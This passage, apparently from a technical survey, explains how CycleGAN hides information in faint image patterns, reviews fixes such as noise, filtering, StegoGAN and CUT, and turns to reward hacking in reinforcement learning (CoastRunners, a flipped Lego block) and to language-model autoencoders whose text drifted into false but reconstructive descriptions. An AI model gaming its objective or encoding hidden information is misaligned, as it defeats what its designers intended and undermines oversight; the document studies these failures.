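Each pattern extended far beyond the tree, but $F$ could still restore the tree after the researchers masked out the distant pixels. When they added a tree's pattern to an entirely different map, it didn't always produce a tree and sometimes caused visible flaws. The code for a tree therefore depends on the rest of the picture.

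### Training as an attack on the second generator

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a network gives a wrong output, often one that the attacker has chosen. Chu and colleagues built such examples for $F$. They picked a target photograph $x^*$ and an unrelated map $y_0$, and kept adjusting the map's pixels in whatever direction brought $F$'s output closer to the target:

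$$y^* = \arg\min_y \|F(y)-x^*\|, \qquad \text{starting from } y_0.$$

This worked from almost any starting map. The finished map looked identical to the original, but $F$ turned it into the chosen photograph. According to Chu and colleagues, the same attack on variational autoencoders, another family of image-generating networks, had needed noticeable changes.

The cycle-consistency loss has nearly the same form. It trains $G$ to produce a map $G(x)$ for which $\|F(G(x))-x\|$ is small, so $G$ learns to do in one step what the attack does by repeated adjustment. The training signal for $G$ also passes back through $F$, so each update uses the exact direction in which tiny changes to the map would improve the reconstruction. Ordinary training therefore leads towards hidden encoding, without the need for a lucky discovery.

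In a normal attack, the target network is fixed or its owners train it to resist. In CycleGAN, the same loss trains both $G$ and $F$, and $F$ lowers it by becoming more responsive to the faint patterns in $G$'s maps. Chu and colleagues say that $F$ can be seen as cooperating, because the change needed to make it output a chosen photograph became smaller as training went on.

They therefore warn that someone can make a trained CycleGAN produce a chosen output by invisibly changing the input, and that other losses that pass one network's output through a second network may have the same weakness.

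### How much a map could hold

A 256 by 256 colour image consists of 196,608 numbers. If a generator can leave each number unchanged or raise or lower it by one grey level, each number can carry $\log_2 3 \approx 1.585$ bits, and the image can carry about 311,600 bits, or 39 kilobytes. These changes could in principle hold a fifth of the uncompressed photograph, which takes up 197 kilobytes, and $G$ only needs to store what the visible map leaves out.

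The 39 kilobytes is an upper bound for changes of that size, and the real figure is probably much lower. The calculation assumes that $G$ can set every number independently and that $F$ can read each one without error. But a convolutional network computes neighbouring pixels from overlapping parts of the input, so it can't set them independently. Using all the space would also cover the map in random speckle, which a discriminator could easily learn to detect. The experiment with the trees is another reason to doubt the figure, because the signal's effect was proportional to its strength, unlike that of a compact code of three symbols.

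A stronger signal, with changes of up to three levels in either direction, would allow seven values and raise the limit to about 69 kilobytes. During training, $G$ passes its output to $F$ without rounding it to whole grey levels, so finer differences are available until someone saves the image. The estimate shows that there is ample space, but not how much of it CycleGAN uses.

### Measurements on other images

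Bashkirova, Usman and Saenko (2019), in *Adversarial Self-Defense for Cycle-Consistent GANs*, test for hidden information indirectly because, they say, it can't be separated from the rest of the translated image and measured directly. After $G$ produces a map, they replace each pixel's colour with the nearest one from the map's proper palette, which removes faint variation, and then reconstruct the photograph with $F$. The increase in reconstruction error is the "honesty" score. A score near zero means that $F$ didn't depend on anything outside the palette.

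They applied this to frames from a video game, which the networks had to turn into label maps, and to aerial photographs and maps. They tested CycleGAN, UNIT (by Liu and colleagues), and MUNIT, which extends UNIT by separating an image's content from its style. The second measure below, sensitivity to noise, sums the change in the reconstruction over a range of noise levels. Lower is better for both measures.

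| Method | Game: honesty | Game: noise | Aerial: honesty | Aerial: noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CycleGAN | 27.4 | 447 | 21.8 | 251 |
| UNIT | 6.4 | 362 | 19.6 | 528 |
| MUNIT with a cycle loss | 2.5 | 245 | 21.4 | 687 |

All three methods score badly on the aerial photographs, so the problem isn't specific to CycleGAN. CycleGAN scores by far the worst on the game frames, but the measure is the difference between two errors, so a network that reconstructs poorly with or without the faint variation also gets a low score, which counts as good. UNIT and MUNIT produced much less accurate label maps for the game than CycleGAN did, which may account for part of their advantage.

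Sensitivity to noise is also an imperfect measure of hidden information, because it could partly reflect a model's general fragility. Bashkirova and colleagues found that UNIT was highly sensitive even when it translated label maps to game frames and back, although a game frame is richer than a label map and has room for all the labels.

In one of their examples, CycleGAN labelled a car in the game partly as a building and partly as a tree, then reconstructed the original car perfectly. This example shows the harm more clearly than the scores do. When $F$ can recover the car from hidden variation, a low cycle-consistency loss is not evidence that $G$ labelled it correctly.

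Bashkirova and colleagues also tried a task where a one-to-one translation exists. They trained CycleGAN to replace one actor with another in computer-generated videos, where both actors performed the same actions with the same background, lighting and viewpoint. Its noise sensitivity was 6.5, compared with 1.1 for a version they trained to tolerate noise. They take this as a sign of hidden encoding, which surprised them. This result is weaker evidence than the black dots, because fragility could produce the same number, but it raises the possibility that hidden encoding doesn't require a mismatch in information.

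A study of cell images supports that possibility. In *Focus on Content not Noise*, Utz, Weise and colleagues (2023) used CycleGAN to turn masks, which show the positions of cell nuclei, into realistic microscope images. Microscope images are the richer domain here, and $G$ could have drawn a nucleus wherever the mask had one. In a severe case, it drew only one visible nucleus, and $F$ still reconstructed the whole mask almost perfectly. Utz and colleagues wanted to use the images to train a network that finds nuclei, so every missing nucleus would have produced a false label.

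They show this case as an illustration and don't report how often it happened. In *Reducing Steganography In Cycle-consistency GANs*, Porav, Musat and Newman (2019) report a related problem with street scenes that CycleGAN had changed from day to night. The pictures were pleasing to look at, but the hidden information made them less suitable for training other networks.

Maps with place names are a purer case of the original mismatch, since nothing in an aerial photograph corresponds to a printed name. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) note in *StegoGAN* that CycleGAN can turn a map into a normal-looking aerial image and then restore the correct town names. They argue that it can only do this by hiding the names in the image. In the other direction, from photograph to map, the same mismatch causes a different fault, because the adversarial loss rewards $G$ for printing names it cannot know.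 The same fault added tumours to images of healthy brains in the experiment by Cohen and colleagues.

### The cycle loss and the discriminator

Only the cycle-consistency loss rewards $G$ for storing the dots as faint variation in the map, so Utz and colleagues say that this loss is what mainly promotes hidden encoding. But the adversarial loss should have prevented it, because generated maps contain texture that real maps lack, and an ideal discriminator would always tell them apart.

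Bashkirova and colleagues suggest that the task is too hard for an actual discriminator because it never sees a real and a generated version of the same scene. This is probably part of the answer, but it can't be all of it, since a network could learn that texture in a flat grey area means a fake without ever seeing a matching pair. Real maps may contain noise, from compression for instance, and a faint signal could be mistaken for it. $G$ also trains against the discriminator throughout, which moves its signal towards whatever patterns the discriminator currently misses.

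A better discriminator might not have stopped $G$ from hiding information. Even an ideal one can raise $G$'s least-squares loss only from ¼ to 1, an increase of 0.75. With a cycle weight of 10, a hidden encoding lowers the weighted cycle loss by more than that whenever it reduces the average reconstruction error by more than 0.075, or about 10 grey levels. In the invented example the error was 0.1, so hiding the details would have lowered the total loss even if the discriminator had identified every generated map as fake.

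For aerial photographs, the cycle-consistency loss is mostly responsible for the hidden information. It rewards reconstructing the photograph from the generated map, which requires detail that an ordinary map doesn't contain, and it is weighted heavily enough to override the discriminator. The discriminator mainly determines what form the extra information takes. If it penalises visible marks but misses faint ones, the generator stores the information in faint marks.

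For the nuclei, by contrast, a translation that drew them visibly could have satisfied the cycle-consistency loss completely, so hiding them gave no advantage on that term. Utz and colleagues point out that missing nuclei hardly affect the discriminator, because a microscope image with fewer nuclei still looks real. Drawing the nuclei and hiding them therefore scored nearly the same on both terms, which makes the loss underspecified. Better detection of faint signals would help in this case, because $G$ can draw the nuclei visibly without increasing the loss.

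Simply reducing the cycle weight did not work well here either. When Bashkirova and colleagues lowered the two weights from 10 to 5 and 3 for the video game, plain CycleGAN produced unreliable translations.

### Whether CycleGAN cheated

Chu and colleagues write that the model learns to "cheat", with the word in quotation marks. A shorter abstract with the same title, by Chu and Zhmoginov (2017), appeared at a workshop called "Machine Deception". Newspapers dropped the quotation marks when they reported the story a year later. UnHerd (2019) objected that the system had followed its instructions mechanically and that any fault lay with the people who wrote them.

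This objection is right about the training process. A student who smuggles notes into an exam knows the rule and tries to hide the notes from the examiner, but CycleGAN has no input that represents what its designers wanted, and no term in its loss refers to human eyesight. The signal is faint because strong variation would raise the adversarial loss, and a side effect is that people can't see it.

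"Cheating" still describes something that "low loss" leaves out. A perfect copy of a photograph's visible content and a hidden encoding of it can have the same cycle-consistency loss, but the designers added the loss to get only the first. In that sense, "cheating" is a loose name for specification gaming, and it misleads only readers who take it as a claim about the network's intentions.

### Round trips through text

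Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of loss to study language models in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They wanted readable descriptions of a model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes internally as it processes text. They trained one network to turn an activation into a paragraph of English and another to turn the paragraph back into the activation. The loss measures the squared error between the original and reconstructed activations, so the paragraph corresponds to CycleGAN's map.

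Fraser-Taliente and colleagues state that nothing in this loss requires the text to be readable, or even related in meaning to the activation. They keep it readable by first training both networks on ordinary summaries and by adding a penalty that limits how far the writing network's behaviour drifts. Their reconstructions account for 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations. The text became more informative over training, though it often contained false details.

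*How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a follow-up on the small model Qwen2.5-7B, tested whether a good reconstruction requires true statements. The experimenters trained one pair of networks from normal summaries and another from deliberately false ones. A separate language model then judged the individual claims in each description.

| Starting summaries | Variance explained | Plausible claims at the start | Plausible claims at the end |
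|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 70% | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 68% | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The second pair reconstructed the activations almost as well as the first, but 99.3% of its claims were implausible. Even in the first pair, training to improve the reconstruction made the claims less plausible. In another run, the experimenters added a sentence about destroying Carthage to every starting summary. Training removed that sentence within 100 steps, although false statements survived. The descriptions had a length limit, and a sentence that never changes carries no information about the activation.

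It is not yet clear that the false descriptions contain a hidden encoding like the one in the maps. The descriptions usually included the correct last word of the original text, and a version that the experimenters trained with only the final paragraph of each summary still explained 67% of the variance. Much of the information may therefore have been stated openly. The experimenters' other hypothesis is that the false claims vary with the text in a regular way that the second network learns to interpret, which would be much closer to what happened with the black dots.

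## Redesigned losses and how they performed

The cycle-consistency loss rewards a hidden encoding because the second generator receives the translated image exactly as the first one produced it. The simplest fixes slightly degrade the image before the second generator receives it, so that faint patterns are lost.

### Damaging the hidden signal

Bashkirova and colleagues trained the noise-tolerant CycleGAN in their actor experiment by adding random noise to each translated image before the second generator received it. With noise $\varepsilon$, the first half of the cycle-consistency loss becomes

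$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\varepsilon}\big[\|F(G(x)+\varepsilon)-x\|_1\big].$$

A standard formula from information theory roughly estimates how much this helps. If the hidden signal typically changes a number by $s$ grey levels and the noise changes it by $n$, each number can carry at most $\tfrac12\log_2(1+s^2/n^2)$ bits. With a signal of 1 and noise of 3, this is 0.076 bits, or about 1.9 kilobytes for a 256 by 256 colour image. Without noise, the limit for changes of one grey level was 39 kilobytes. The generator can raise the limit to about 6.5 kilobytes by doubling the signal to 2, but the discriminator can detect a stronger signal more easily.

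Porav and colleagues instead put a denoising network between the two generators and kept its weights frozen during training. If it had trained along with the generators, the cycle-consistency loss would have rewarded it for letting the signal through.

For their images of cell nuclei, Utz and colleagues used a filter that needs less computation. It relies on the discrete cosine transform, which JPEG compression also uses, to describe an image as a sum of wave patterns from coarse to fine. They removed the finest half of the patterns, turned the result back into an image and gave it to the second generator. The discriminator still received the unfiltered image.

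To compare the repairs, the researchers used each method to translate 1,500 artificial masks into microscope images, and repeated this three times from different starting weights. They then trained a separate network on only the generated images to find nuclei, and tested it on real images. The results below are F1 scores in percent, which combine the share of reported nuclei that are real with the share of real nuclei that the network found. The strict test requires a closer overlap between the reported and real outlines.

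| Repair | Varied images | Varied, strict | Uniform images | Uniform, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6 | 43.3 | 92.1 | 77.3 |
| Frequency filter | 74.0 | 67.4 | 94.1 | 85.7 |
| Denoising network | 74.7 | 62.4 | 90.3 | 82.6 |
| Added noise | 50.3 | 44.5 | 79.1 | 61.1 |

On the varied images, the filter raised the share of reported nuclei that were real from 74.3% to 94.0%, while the share of real nuclei found fell from 63.7% to 61.1%. We'd expect this if the unrepaired CycleGAN had been producing labels for nuclei that its pictures didn't show. The denoising network did about as well on the looser test, but its reconstructed masks still contained some nuclei that were missing from the pictures, so part of the hidden signal had survived.

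Adding noise seemed to remove the hidden encoding, but it also made the results erratic, with a spread of ±37 points across the three runs on the varied images. Utz and colleagues think the noise made training less stable.

None of these repairs made the generator draw every nucleus in the mask. The pictures still differed from their input masks, so the researchers used the reconstructed mask as the label instead. This works when any correctly labelled picture will do, but not when someone needs a faithful translation of a particular image.

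The filter also removes real fine detail, such as small bright spots inside the nuclei, and it leaves half of the wave patterns available for a hidden signal. Utz and colleagues saw no sign of one in the filtered version, but they judged this by looking at the images.

Blocking the hidden encoding makes copying more competitive. In the invented example of the aerial photographs, a map with no hidden detail left a weighted reconstruction error of 1. Leaving the identity loss aside, the translator's total loss is 0.5 if it can hide the missing detail undetected and 1.5 if it can't. Copying still has a loss of about 2, because mild noise or filtering does little damage to a copy. Translation's advantage over copying therefore falls from 1.5 to 0.5, so a designer who adds noise should probably lower the cycle weight too.

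### Giving the missing detail somewhere to go

A designer could stop requiring the model to reconstruct the photograph from the map, since a map with no hidden data lacks some of the photograph's detail. Wu and colleagues mention methods that omit this step from the poorer domain back to the richer one. The risk is mode collapse, as in the Cityscapes runs that enforced cycle consistency in only one direction.

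Another option is to have the first generator produce a separate code $c(x)$ for the details the map leaves out. The loss then compares $F(G(x),c(x))$ with $x$, and the generators can bring it to zero without hiding information in the map.

Wang and Lin tried something similar. They gave each generator an extra channel of random noise as input and an extra output channel, which a discriminator pushed towards the same distribution as the noise. They couldn't match the original CycleGAN in the same training time, and suspected that a whole channel of noise was too much randomness.

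*Diverse Image-to-Image Translation via Disentangled Representations* (Lee, Tseng and colleagues, 2018) presents a fuller version. Its system splits each image into a content code, in a space shared by both domains, and an attribute code, in a space specific to one domain. Changing the attribute code gives different translations of the same image.

This did not make the translations more faithful in later tests. When Wu and colleagues translated aerial photographs into French topographic maps, the system from Lee and colleagues got 36.9% of the pixels close to correct, while CycleGAN got 57.6%. The comparison is a little unfair to Lee and colleagues' system, because its varied outputs will often differ from the single correct map.

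A separate code also creates a new shortcut. If the code can hold the entire photograph, $F$ can restore the photograph without using the map, and the cycle-consistency loss no longer requires the map to match the photograph. The design therefore has to limit what goes into the code.

### Using the hidden signal to find unmatched content

StegoGAN, the system that Wu and colleagues built, includes such a limit. They designed it for content that exists in only one domain, such as place names. As before, $G$ turns photographs into maps and $F$ does the reverse. Training works as follows:

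1. The first layers of $F$ turn a real map into an internal representation $z$. A small extra network $M$ gives every part of $z$ a score from 0 to 1, where 1 means that nothing in a photograph corresponds to it.
2. $F$ produces its photograph from $(1-M(z))\odot z$, where $\odot$ multiplies number by number. The place names should be missing from this part.
3. $G$ turns the photograph back into a map after the addition of weak noise. It also receives the part that $M$ set aside, $M(z)\odot z$, so the names can return without a hidden pattern in the photograph.
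4. When $G$ translates a real photograph, it again receives the names from a real map. The discriminator gets a map with names on it, and $G$ has no need to invent any.
5. $G$ also translates the photograph without this help. An extra loss makes the two versions agree wherever $M$ found nothing unusual, and the version without help is the one that users get.

The researchers tested this on images where any unmatched content had to be an error. Their French training maps had place names, but their 900 test maps had none. StegoGAN got 74.8% of the pixels close to correct, 17 percentage points more than CycleGAN. For brain scans, they trained with healthy patients in the source domain, while 60% of the target scans showed tumours. On 335 healthy test scans, a tumour detector wrongly marked 21.9 of every 10,000 pixels as tumour with CycleGAN and 1.1 with StegoGAN.

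A third test used aerial photographs without highways and varied the share of training maps that showed highways. As that share rose, the other methods generated more false highways, while StegoGAN generated none at any level.

The loss penalises large scores to keep $M$ from setting everything aside. When Wu and colleagues removed this penalty, the Fréchet inception distance on the highway maps worsened from 77.3 to 271.1. They explain that the network could then send all of its information down the side route, which is the shortcut that an unlimited code allows.

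The weight of the penalty needs careful tuning because a higher weight makes the images look better but lets more invented content through. The mask is also rough. In the version Wu and colleagues used, only about 26% of the area it marked on the French maps was text, and it often included rivers and highways. They acknowledge that "unmatchable" is subjective, since any two datasets differ if we look closely enough.

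No source scan in their tests contained a tumour, so leaving tumours out was always correct. In a hospital where some patients have tumours, a network that has learned to leave tumours out might omit a real one. The experiment by Cohen and colleagues, where half of the source scans showed tumours, would be a harder test.

### Loosening the comparison with the original

To let a reconstructed zebra have different stripes from the original, Wang and Lin replaced each half of the cycle-consistency loss with

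$$\lambda_t\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big[w(x)\big(\gamma_t\|f(F(G(x)))-f(x)\|_1+(1-\gamma_t)\|F(G(x))-x\|_1\big)\Big].$$

The function $f$ takes features from the last layer of the discriminator, which has presumably learned what stripes look like. The share of the feature comparison, $\gamma_t$, starts low and rises almost to 1 as the discriminator improves, while the overall weight $\lambda_t$ falls. The factor $w(x)$ is the discriminator's score for the generated image, so the round trip matters less when the picture in the middle is unrealistic. (Their printed formula uses the score of the original image, but their explanation describes the generated one.)

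This greatly weakens the pixel comparison. In the earlier zebra example, misplaced stripes added 1.25 to the loss. With $\gamma_t=0.9$ and the weight still at 10, the pixel part adds only 0.125. How much the feature part adds depends on what the discriminator has learned, and its training doesn't reward learning features that identify this particular zebra.

The factor $w(x)$ could give an obvious fake a lower loss than a more convincing translation. Suppose the reconstruction error is 0.2. A translation that the discriminator scores at 0.5 has a loss of $0.25+0.5\times10\times0.2=1.25$, but one that it scores at 0 has a loss of only 1, because the cycle-consistency loss disappears. A designer can avoid this by treating $w(x)$ as a fixed number when updating the generator.

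Wang and Lin tested their changes on horses and zebras. They reported no scores, only pictures they picked by hand from the training images. The translations generally look more realistic than CycleGAN's and the reconstructions less exact, as intended. The factor $w(x)$ made little difference, and the results were very sensitive to the settings. They did not try a task that requires a change of shape, so we don't know whether a looser cycle-consistency loss would have turned the dogs into cats.

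Park and colleagues went further in 2020 and removed the round trip altogether. Their method, known as CUT, compares patches of the output with patches of the input. Its contrastive loss has the form

$$-\log\frac{e^{s_+/\tau}}{e^{s_+/\tau}+\sum_j e^{s_j/\tau}},$$

where $s_+$ measures how similar an output patch is to the input patch in the same place, each $s_j$ measures its similarity to an input patch from elsewhere, and $\tau$ sets how sharply the loss reacts to differences. The network compares learned features, not pixels.

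The contrastive loss tolerates change because it depends on how similar an output patch is to its own source relative to other patches. Suppose $\tau=0.1$ and an output patch has a similarity of 0.2 to three other patches. If it is an exact copy of its source, with a similarity of 1, the loss is 0.001. If repainting lowers that similarity to 0.6, the loss is still only 0.05. The exact copy has a lower loss, so the objective still favours keeping the input, but more weakly.

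*CycleDiff* lists Fréchet inception distances for CycleGAN, CUT and its own diffusion-based method. Many of the figures come from other papers, so the conditions may differ.

| Task | CycleGAN | CUT | CycleDiff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse to zebra | 77.2 | 45.5 | 43.8 |
| Labels to street photographs | 76.3 | 56.4 | 45.1 |
| Map to aerial photograph | 54.6 | 56.1 | 53.2 |
| Cat to dog | 85.9 | 76.2 | 49.8 |
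| Wild animal to dog | 84.0 | 92.9 | 48.6 |
| Dog to cat | 107.7 | – | 26.5 |

CUT improved greatly on CycleGAN where the task is mostly a change of texture, as with horses and zebras. Where an animal's shape has to change, it did slightly better in one case and worse in another. Removing the cycle loss did not stop CUT from preserving its input. *CycleDiff* also reports that CUT's cat-to-dog outputs had the highest structural similarity to their inputs, at 0.601 out of 1, and notes that they had changed very little.

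CUT didn't stop invented content either, because it keeps the adversarial loss. In the brain scan test by Wu and colleagues, CUT produced 17.0 false tumour pixels per 10,000, not far below CycleGAN's 21.9.

CUT has no second generator to read a hidden encoding of the whole image. However, a network still has to match each output patch to its input patch, and a faint mark would help it do so. Chu and colleagues warned about this kind of loss in general, but the published comparisons of CUT discussed here don't test for such marks.

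### Matching labelled groups

To correct wrong pairings, the loss needs some information about which images belong together. Shrestha and Fu proposed in 2024 to divide both domains into labelled groups and to match each group separately. In place of one condition on the whole domains, the generator has to satisfy

$$G_\sharp\,p_X(\cdot\mid u_i)=p_Y(\cdot\mid u_i)\quad\text{for every label } u_i,$$

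which means that the translated images with a given label must have the same distribution as the real target images with that label.

In the two-camera example, suppose someone labels every scene as dark or bright, where the dark half has readings below 0 on the first camera and below 3 on the second. Dark scenes average about −0.8 on the first camera and 2.2 on the second. The right map, $x+3$, turns −0.8 into 2.2. The reversed map, $3-x$, turns it into 3.8, so a discriminator that compares only dark scenes can detect the error.

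Labels rule out a wrong solution only if it moves images between groups. If the groups are digits, a translation can no longer swap 2s with 6s, but it could still swap slanted 2s with upright 2s when both are equally common. More varied labels allow fewer such swaps. But somebody has to label every image in both domains, and Shrestha and colleagues point out that for some data, such as measurements of developing cells, it isn't clear what the labels should be.

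### When a single pair is enough

Shrestha and colleagues proved a theorem in 2026 that needs only one matched pair instead of all those labels. It requires the right map to have a property they call structural sparsity: for each input number $k$, there is a set of output numbers such that $k$ is the only input number that affects every output number in the set.

A small example has three inputs and three outputs. Output 1 depends on inputs 1 and 2, output 2 on inputs 1 and 3, and output 3 on inputs 2 and 3. Outputs 1 and 2 share only input 1, outputs 1 and 3 share only input 2, and outputs 2 and 3 share only input 3, so the condition holds. It fails if every output depends on every input.

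Rotating a picture satisfies the condition exactly, because each output pixel depends on only one input pixel. Shrestha and colleagues also expect it to hold approximately for removing noise, sharpening images and other tasks where each part of the output depends on a small neighbourhood of the input. It is less clear whether the condition holds for translating between dogs and cats.

Training then looks for the reversible map with the fewest such dependencies that matches the target distribution and translates the known pair correctly. With one more technical condition, which rules out degenerate cases, the only solution is the right map. The proof has three steps:

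1. Sparsity narrows the candidates. An earlier theorem about separating mixed signals implies that a solution with the fewest dependencies can differ from the right map in only two ways. It can shuffle the input coordinates, and it can transform each coordinate separately.
2. Matching the distribution leaves finitely many candidates. A smooth, reversible function can turn one distribution of single numbers into another in only two ways, one that keeps the order and one that reverses it. With $D$ coordinates there are at most $2^D$ combinations of these for each of the $D!$ shuffles.
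3. The pair rules out the rest. A reversed coordinate agrees with the right one at a single value, and a shuffled image agrees with the original only in special cases that have zero probability. A finite number of zero-probability cases still has zero probability, so a randomly chosen pair exposes every wrong candidate.

With one coordinate, as in the camera example, the first two steps leave only two maps, $x+3$ and $3-x$. They agree only at $x=0$, so a single matched scene with readings of 2 and 5 is enough to identify $x+3$ as the correct map.

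The theorem applies less neatly to images. A digit image of 32 by 32 pixels has 1,024 coordinates, and a wrong map that reverses one of them would fit the known pair almost perfectly. The theorem excludes this map because the fit isn't exact, but a training run that stops short of the best possible loss may not. Many pixels are also black in nearly every digit image, which doesn't fit the smooth distributions that the proof assumes.

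### From the theorem to a training loss

The practical loss adds three terms to the adversarial loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GAN}}+\lambda_{1}\|G(x_1)-y_1\|_2^2+\lambda_{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{x,z}\left\|\frac{G(x+\delta z)-G(x)}{\delta}\right\|_1+\lambda_{3}\,\mathbb{E}_x\|F(G(x))-x\|_1.$$

The first added term measures the error on the known pair $(x_1,y_1)$. The second encourages sparsity by changing a small random set of input pixels, $z$, and measuring how much of the output changes. The third is half of CycleGAN's cycle-consistency loss, which keeps the map reversible.

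Testing the pixels one at a time would take 1,024 extra runs of the network for each digit. Shrestha and colleagues instead changed about 100 at once and proved that, if no output depends on more than 10 inputs, the resulting count of dependencies averages between 56% and 100% of the true number. They also had to replace a standard layer, instance normalisation, because it makes every pixel depend on all the others in its channel.

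They tested the method on two tasks that rotate the image by 90 degrees, which makes wrong pairings easy to detect. One task converts upright digits into rotated digits, and the other converts outline drawings of shoes into rotated photographs. The digit score is the average pixel error and the shoe score is a distance between features from a pretrained network, so lower is better for both.

| Method | Extra information | Digits | Shoes |
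|---|---|---|---|
| CycleGAN | None | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| CUT | None | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Labelled groups | A label for every image | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Sparsity with pairs | 1 pair (digits), 10 pairs (shoes) | 0.20 | 0.32 |

CUT scored poorly on the digits because it compares patches in the same position, and a rotation moves nearly every patch.

Adding the sparsity term and the pair reduced the error only when both were used. On the digits, the adversarial and reversibility terms alone gave an error of 0.50. Adding only the sparsity term raised it to 0.63, adding only the pair raised it to 0.65, and adding both lowered it to 0.20. This is good evidence for the theory, since the proof requires both. The choice of pair mattered somewhat. In five shorter runs with different random pairs, the error averaged 0.37 with a standard deviation of 0.09.

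The shoes needed more pairs than the theorem requires. With 1, 2, 5 and 10 pairs, the scores were 0.400, 0.390, 0.379 and 0.320 (lower is better). The score with one pair was slightly worse than that of StarGAN v2, an existing method that scored 0.39 without pairs. Shrestha and colleagues attribute the need for extra pairs to maps that are only approximately sparse and to training that doesn't reach the best loss.

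In the shoe comparison, the loss was probably not the only difference from CycleGAN, because the method worked on compressed images from a pretrained model. The comparison also doesn't include results for ten pairs without the sparsity term, and ten examples might help a good deal on their own. Ten pairs take far less work to collect than labels for thousands of images, but the analysis assumes exact pairs, and two medical scans of the same patient from different machines rarely align pixel for pixel.

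### What a diffusion-based translator keeps

CycleGAN's loss is still used with newer image generators. *CycleDiff* trains a diffusion model for each domain and translates an estimate of the clean image at every step of noise removal. Its translation networks train on least-squares adversarial, cycle-consistency and identity losses, with CycleGAN's default weights of 1, 10 and 5. *CycleDiff* adds a diffusion loss, a small contrastive loss on the discriminator's output, and a perceptual loss that compares the reconstruction with the original through a pretrained network, much as Wang and Lin compared discriminator features.

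The dog-to-cat result gives some support to Zhu and colleagues' suspicion that the dogs came out unchanged because of their generators. The distance between CycleDiff's outputs and real cat pictures is 26.5, compared with 107.7 for CycleGAN. The cycle-consistency and identity losses evidently don't prevent dogs from being turned into cats when the rest of the system is strong enough.

But the loss may still have been at fault in the original case. CycleDiff applies its losses to compressed images, so a weight of 10 doesn't penalise pixel errors as it did in CycleGAN. Its final picture also comes from a diffusion model trained only on cats, which pulls the result towards cats whatever the translation networks do. And this outcome is consistent with the break-even calculation for a system that reconstructs its inputs accurately.

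*CycleDiff* doesn't show how much the old cycle-consistency and identity losses contribute, because its ablations never removed either one. Removing the perceptual and contrastive losses raised the distance by only 2 to 3 points, while removing the joint training of the two parts doubled it to 52.8. The paper also doesn't test for a hidden encoding, which the cycle-consistency loss may still reward. The method is slower than CUT, taking 4.9 seconds per image compared with 0.24.

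Better images don't mean the pairings are correct, either. The 2026 comparison by Shrestha and colleagues included eleven other methods but no diffusion-based translator, so it doesn't show whether one would have kept the digits' identities.

### Checks before training

Designers could have found several of these problems without training a model. The easiest check is to calculate the loss by hand for trivial solutions: a generator that copies its input, one that always produces the same picture and, if there is a side channel, one that sends everything through it. The sparsity loss shows that this check is useful even when a theorem supports the redesigned loss. A copy is perfectly reversible and each of its outputs depends on a single input, so it gets the best possible score for reversibility and for the number of dependencies. Only the adversarial loss and the known pairs penalize copying,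 so their weights have to be large enough to prevent it.

The designer can then check whether a solution that hides no information could bring each term to zero. For photographs and maps, this means estimating how much of the photograph nobody could restore from a correct map. If the missing detail adds more than 0.75 to the weighted loss, hiding that detail in the map lowers the total loss even when the discriminator catches every fake. In that case the designer should lower the weight, drop that half of the cycle or provide a limited side channel before training starts.

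To deal with wrong pairings, a designer needs a list of the transformations that the loss can't detect. These include any reversible change that leaves the collection looking equally realistic, such as mirroring a brain scan, swapping the labels for trees and buildings, or exchanging one digit for another. The list also helps the designer choose labels or matched pairs. For example, a pair of scans showing a tumour on the left can reveal mirroring, while a pair from a patient with a nearly symmetrical brain can't. In the camera example, the two maps give the same result only for the most typical scene, with a reading of 0, so a designer who picks an "average" example may pick the least useful one.

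Finally, the designer should keep a measure for evaluation that the loss doesn't contain, such as the error on a few matched pairs, a count of false tumours in healthy scans, or the accuracy of another network trained on the outputs. The designer should also score the trivial solutions on this measure. Structural similarity to the input, for example, would be a poor choice for turning cats into dogs, because a generator that returned every cat unchanged would get a perfect score.

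## The same gap in reinforcement learning and language models

Designers in other fields also train systems on a substitute for what they want. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent takes actions in an environment, receives a number called a reward, and learns to collect as much reward as it can. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, describe a collection of about 60 cases of specification gaming, in which a system satisfies the literal objective without achieving the intended outcome. Researchers usually call this behavior reward hacking when the objective is a reward.

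In one case, the designers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. They rewarded the agent for the height of the red block's bottom face while the arm wasn't touching the block. Lifting and placing the block is fairly difficult, so the agent flipped it over instead, which also raised its bottom face. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a better reward would also require the red block's top face to be above its bottom face and the two blocks to line up. Designers can easily forget one of these conditions.

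OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known case, which involves the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Players earn points by hitting targets along the course, and the researchers assumed the score would reflect progress in the race. Their agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but scored on average 20% more than human players.

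According to Krakovna and colleagues, finding a loophole is a sign of a capable algorithm when a researcher is using a game to compare how much reward learning algorithms get. It is a failure when the researcher wants the blocks stacked and ends up with one lying upside down. Even then, the algorithm did its job, and the fault is in the task specification, which includes the training environment as well as the reward.

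They also expect correct specification to matter more as algorithms improve, because a very good algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a weaker one would miss. CycleGAN only partly supports this, because more capable generators can hide more information but can also translate more accurately.

### Added rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

The targets in the boat race are a form of reward shaping, extra reward for steps that should lead to the final goal. Agents often learn slowly without it. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) shows which extra rewards a designer can safely add.

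Klassen (2016), in seminar slides on that paper, illustrates the problem with a bicycle that has to travel along a row of four positions to a goal. Each move between positions has a reward of $-1$ and the final move to the goal has a reward of 100, so going straight there from the first position earns $-3+100=97$. To speed up learning, a designer might add 3 to the reward for each forward move between positions, which raises the total for the direct route to 106. But a forward move now earns 2 and a backward move still earns $-1$, so the bicycle gains 1 each time it goes forward and back. It can collect more than 106 by making 107 such round trips, without ever reaching the goal.

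The designer can fix this by also subtracting 3 for each backward move. Going forward and back then gives a total reward of −2, as it did originally, and the direct route still earns 106.

The general method gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential. In the bicycle example, the potentials of the four positions are 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal also has 9. The added reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ is

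$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s),$$

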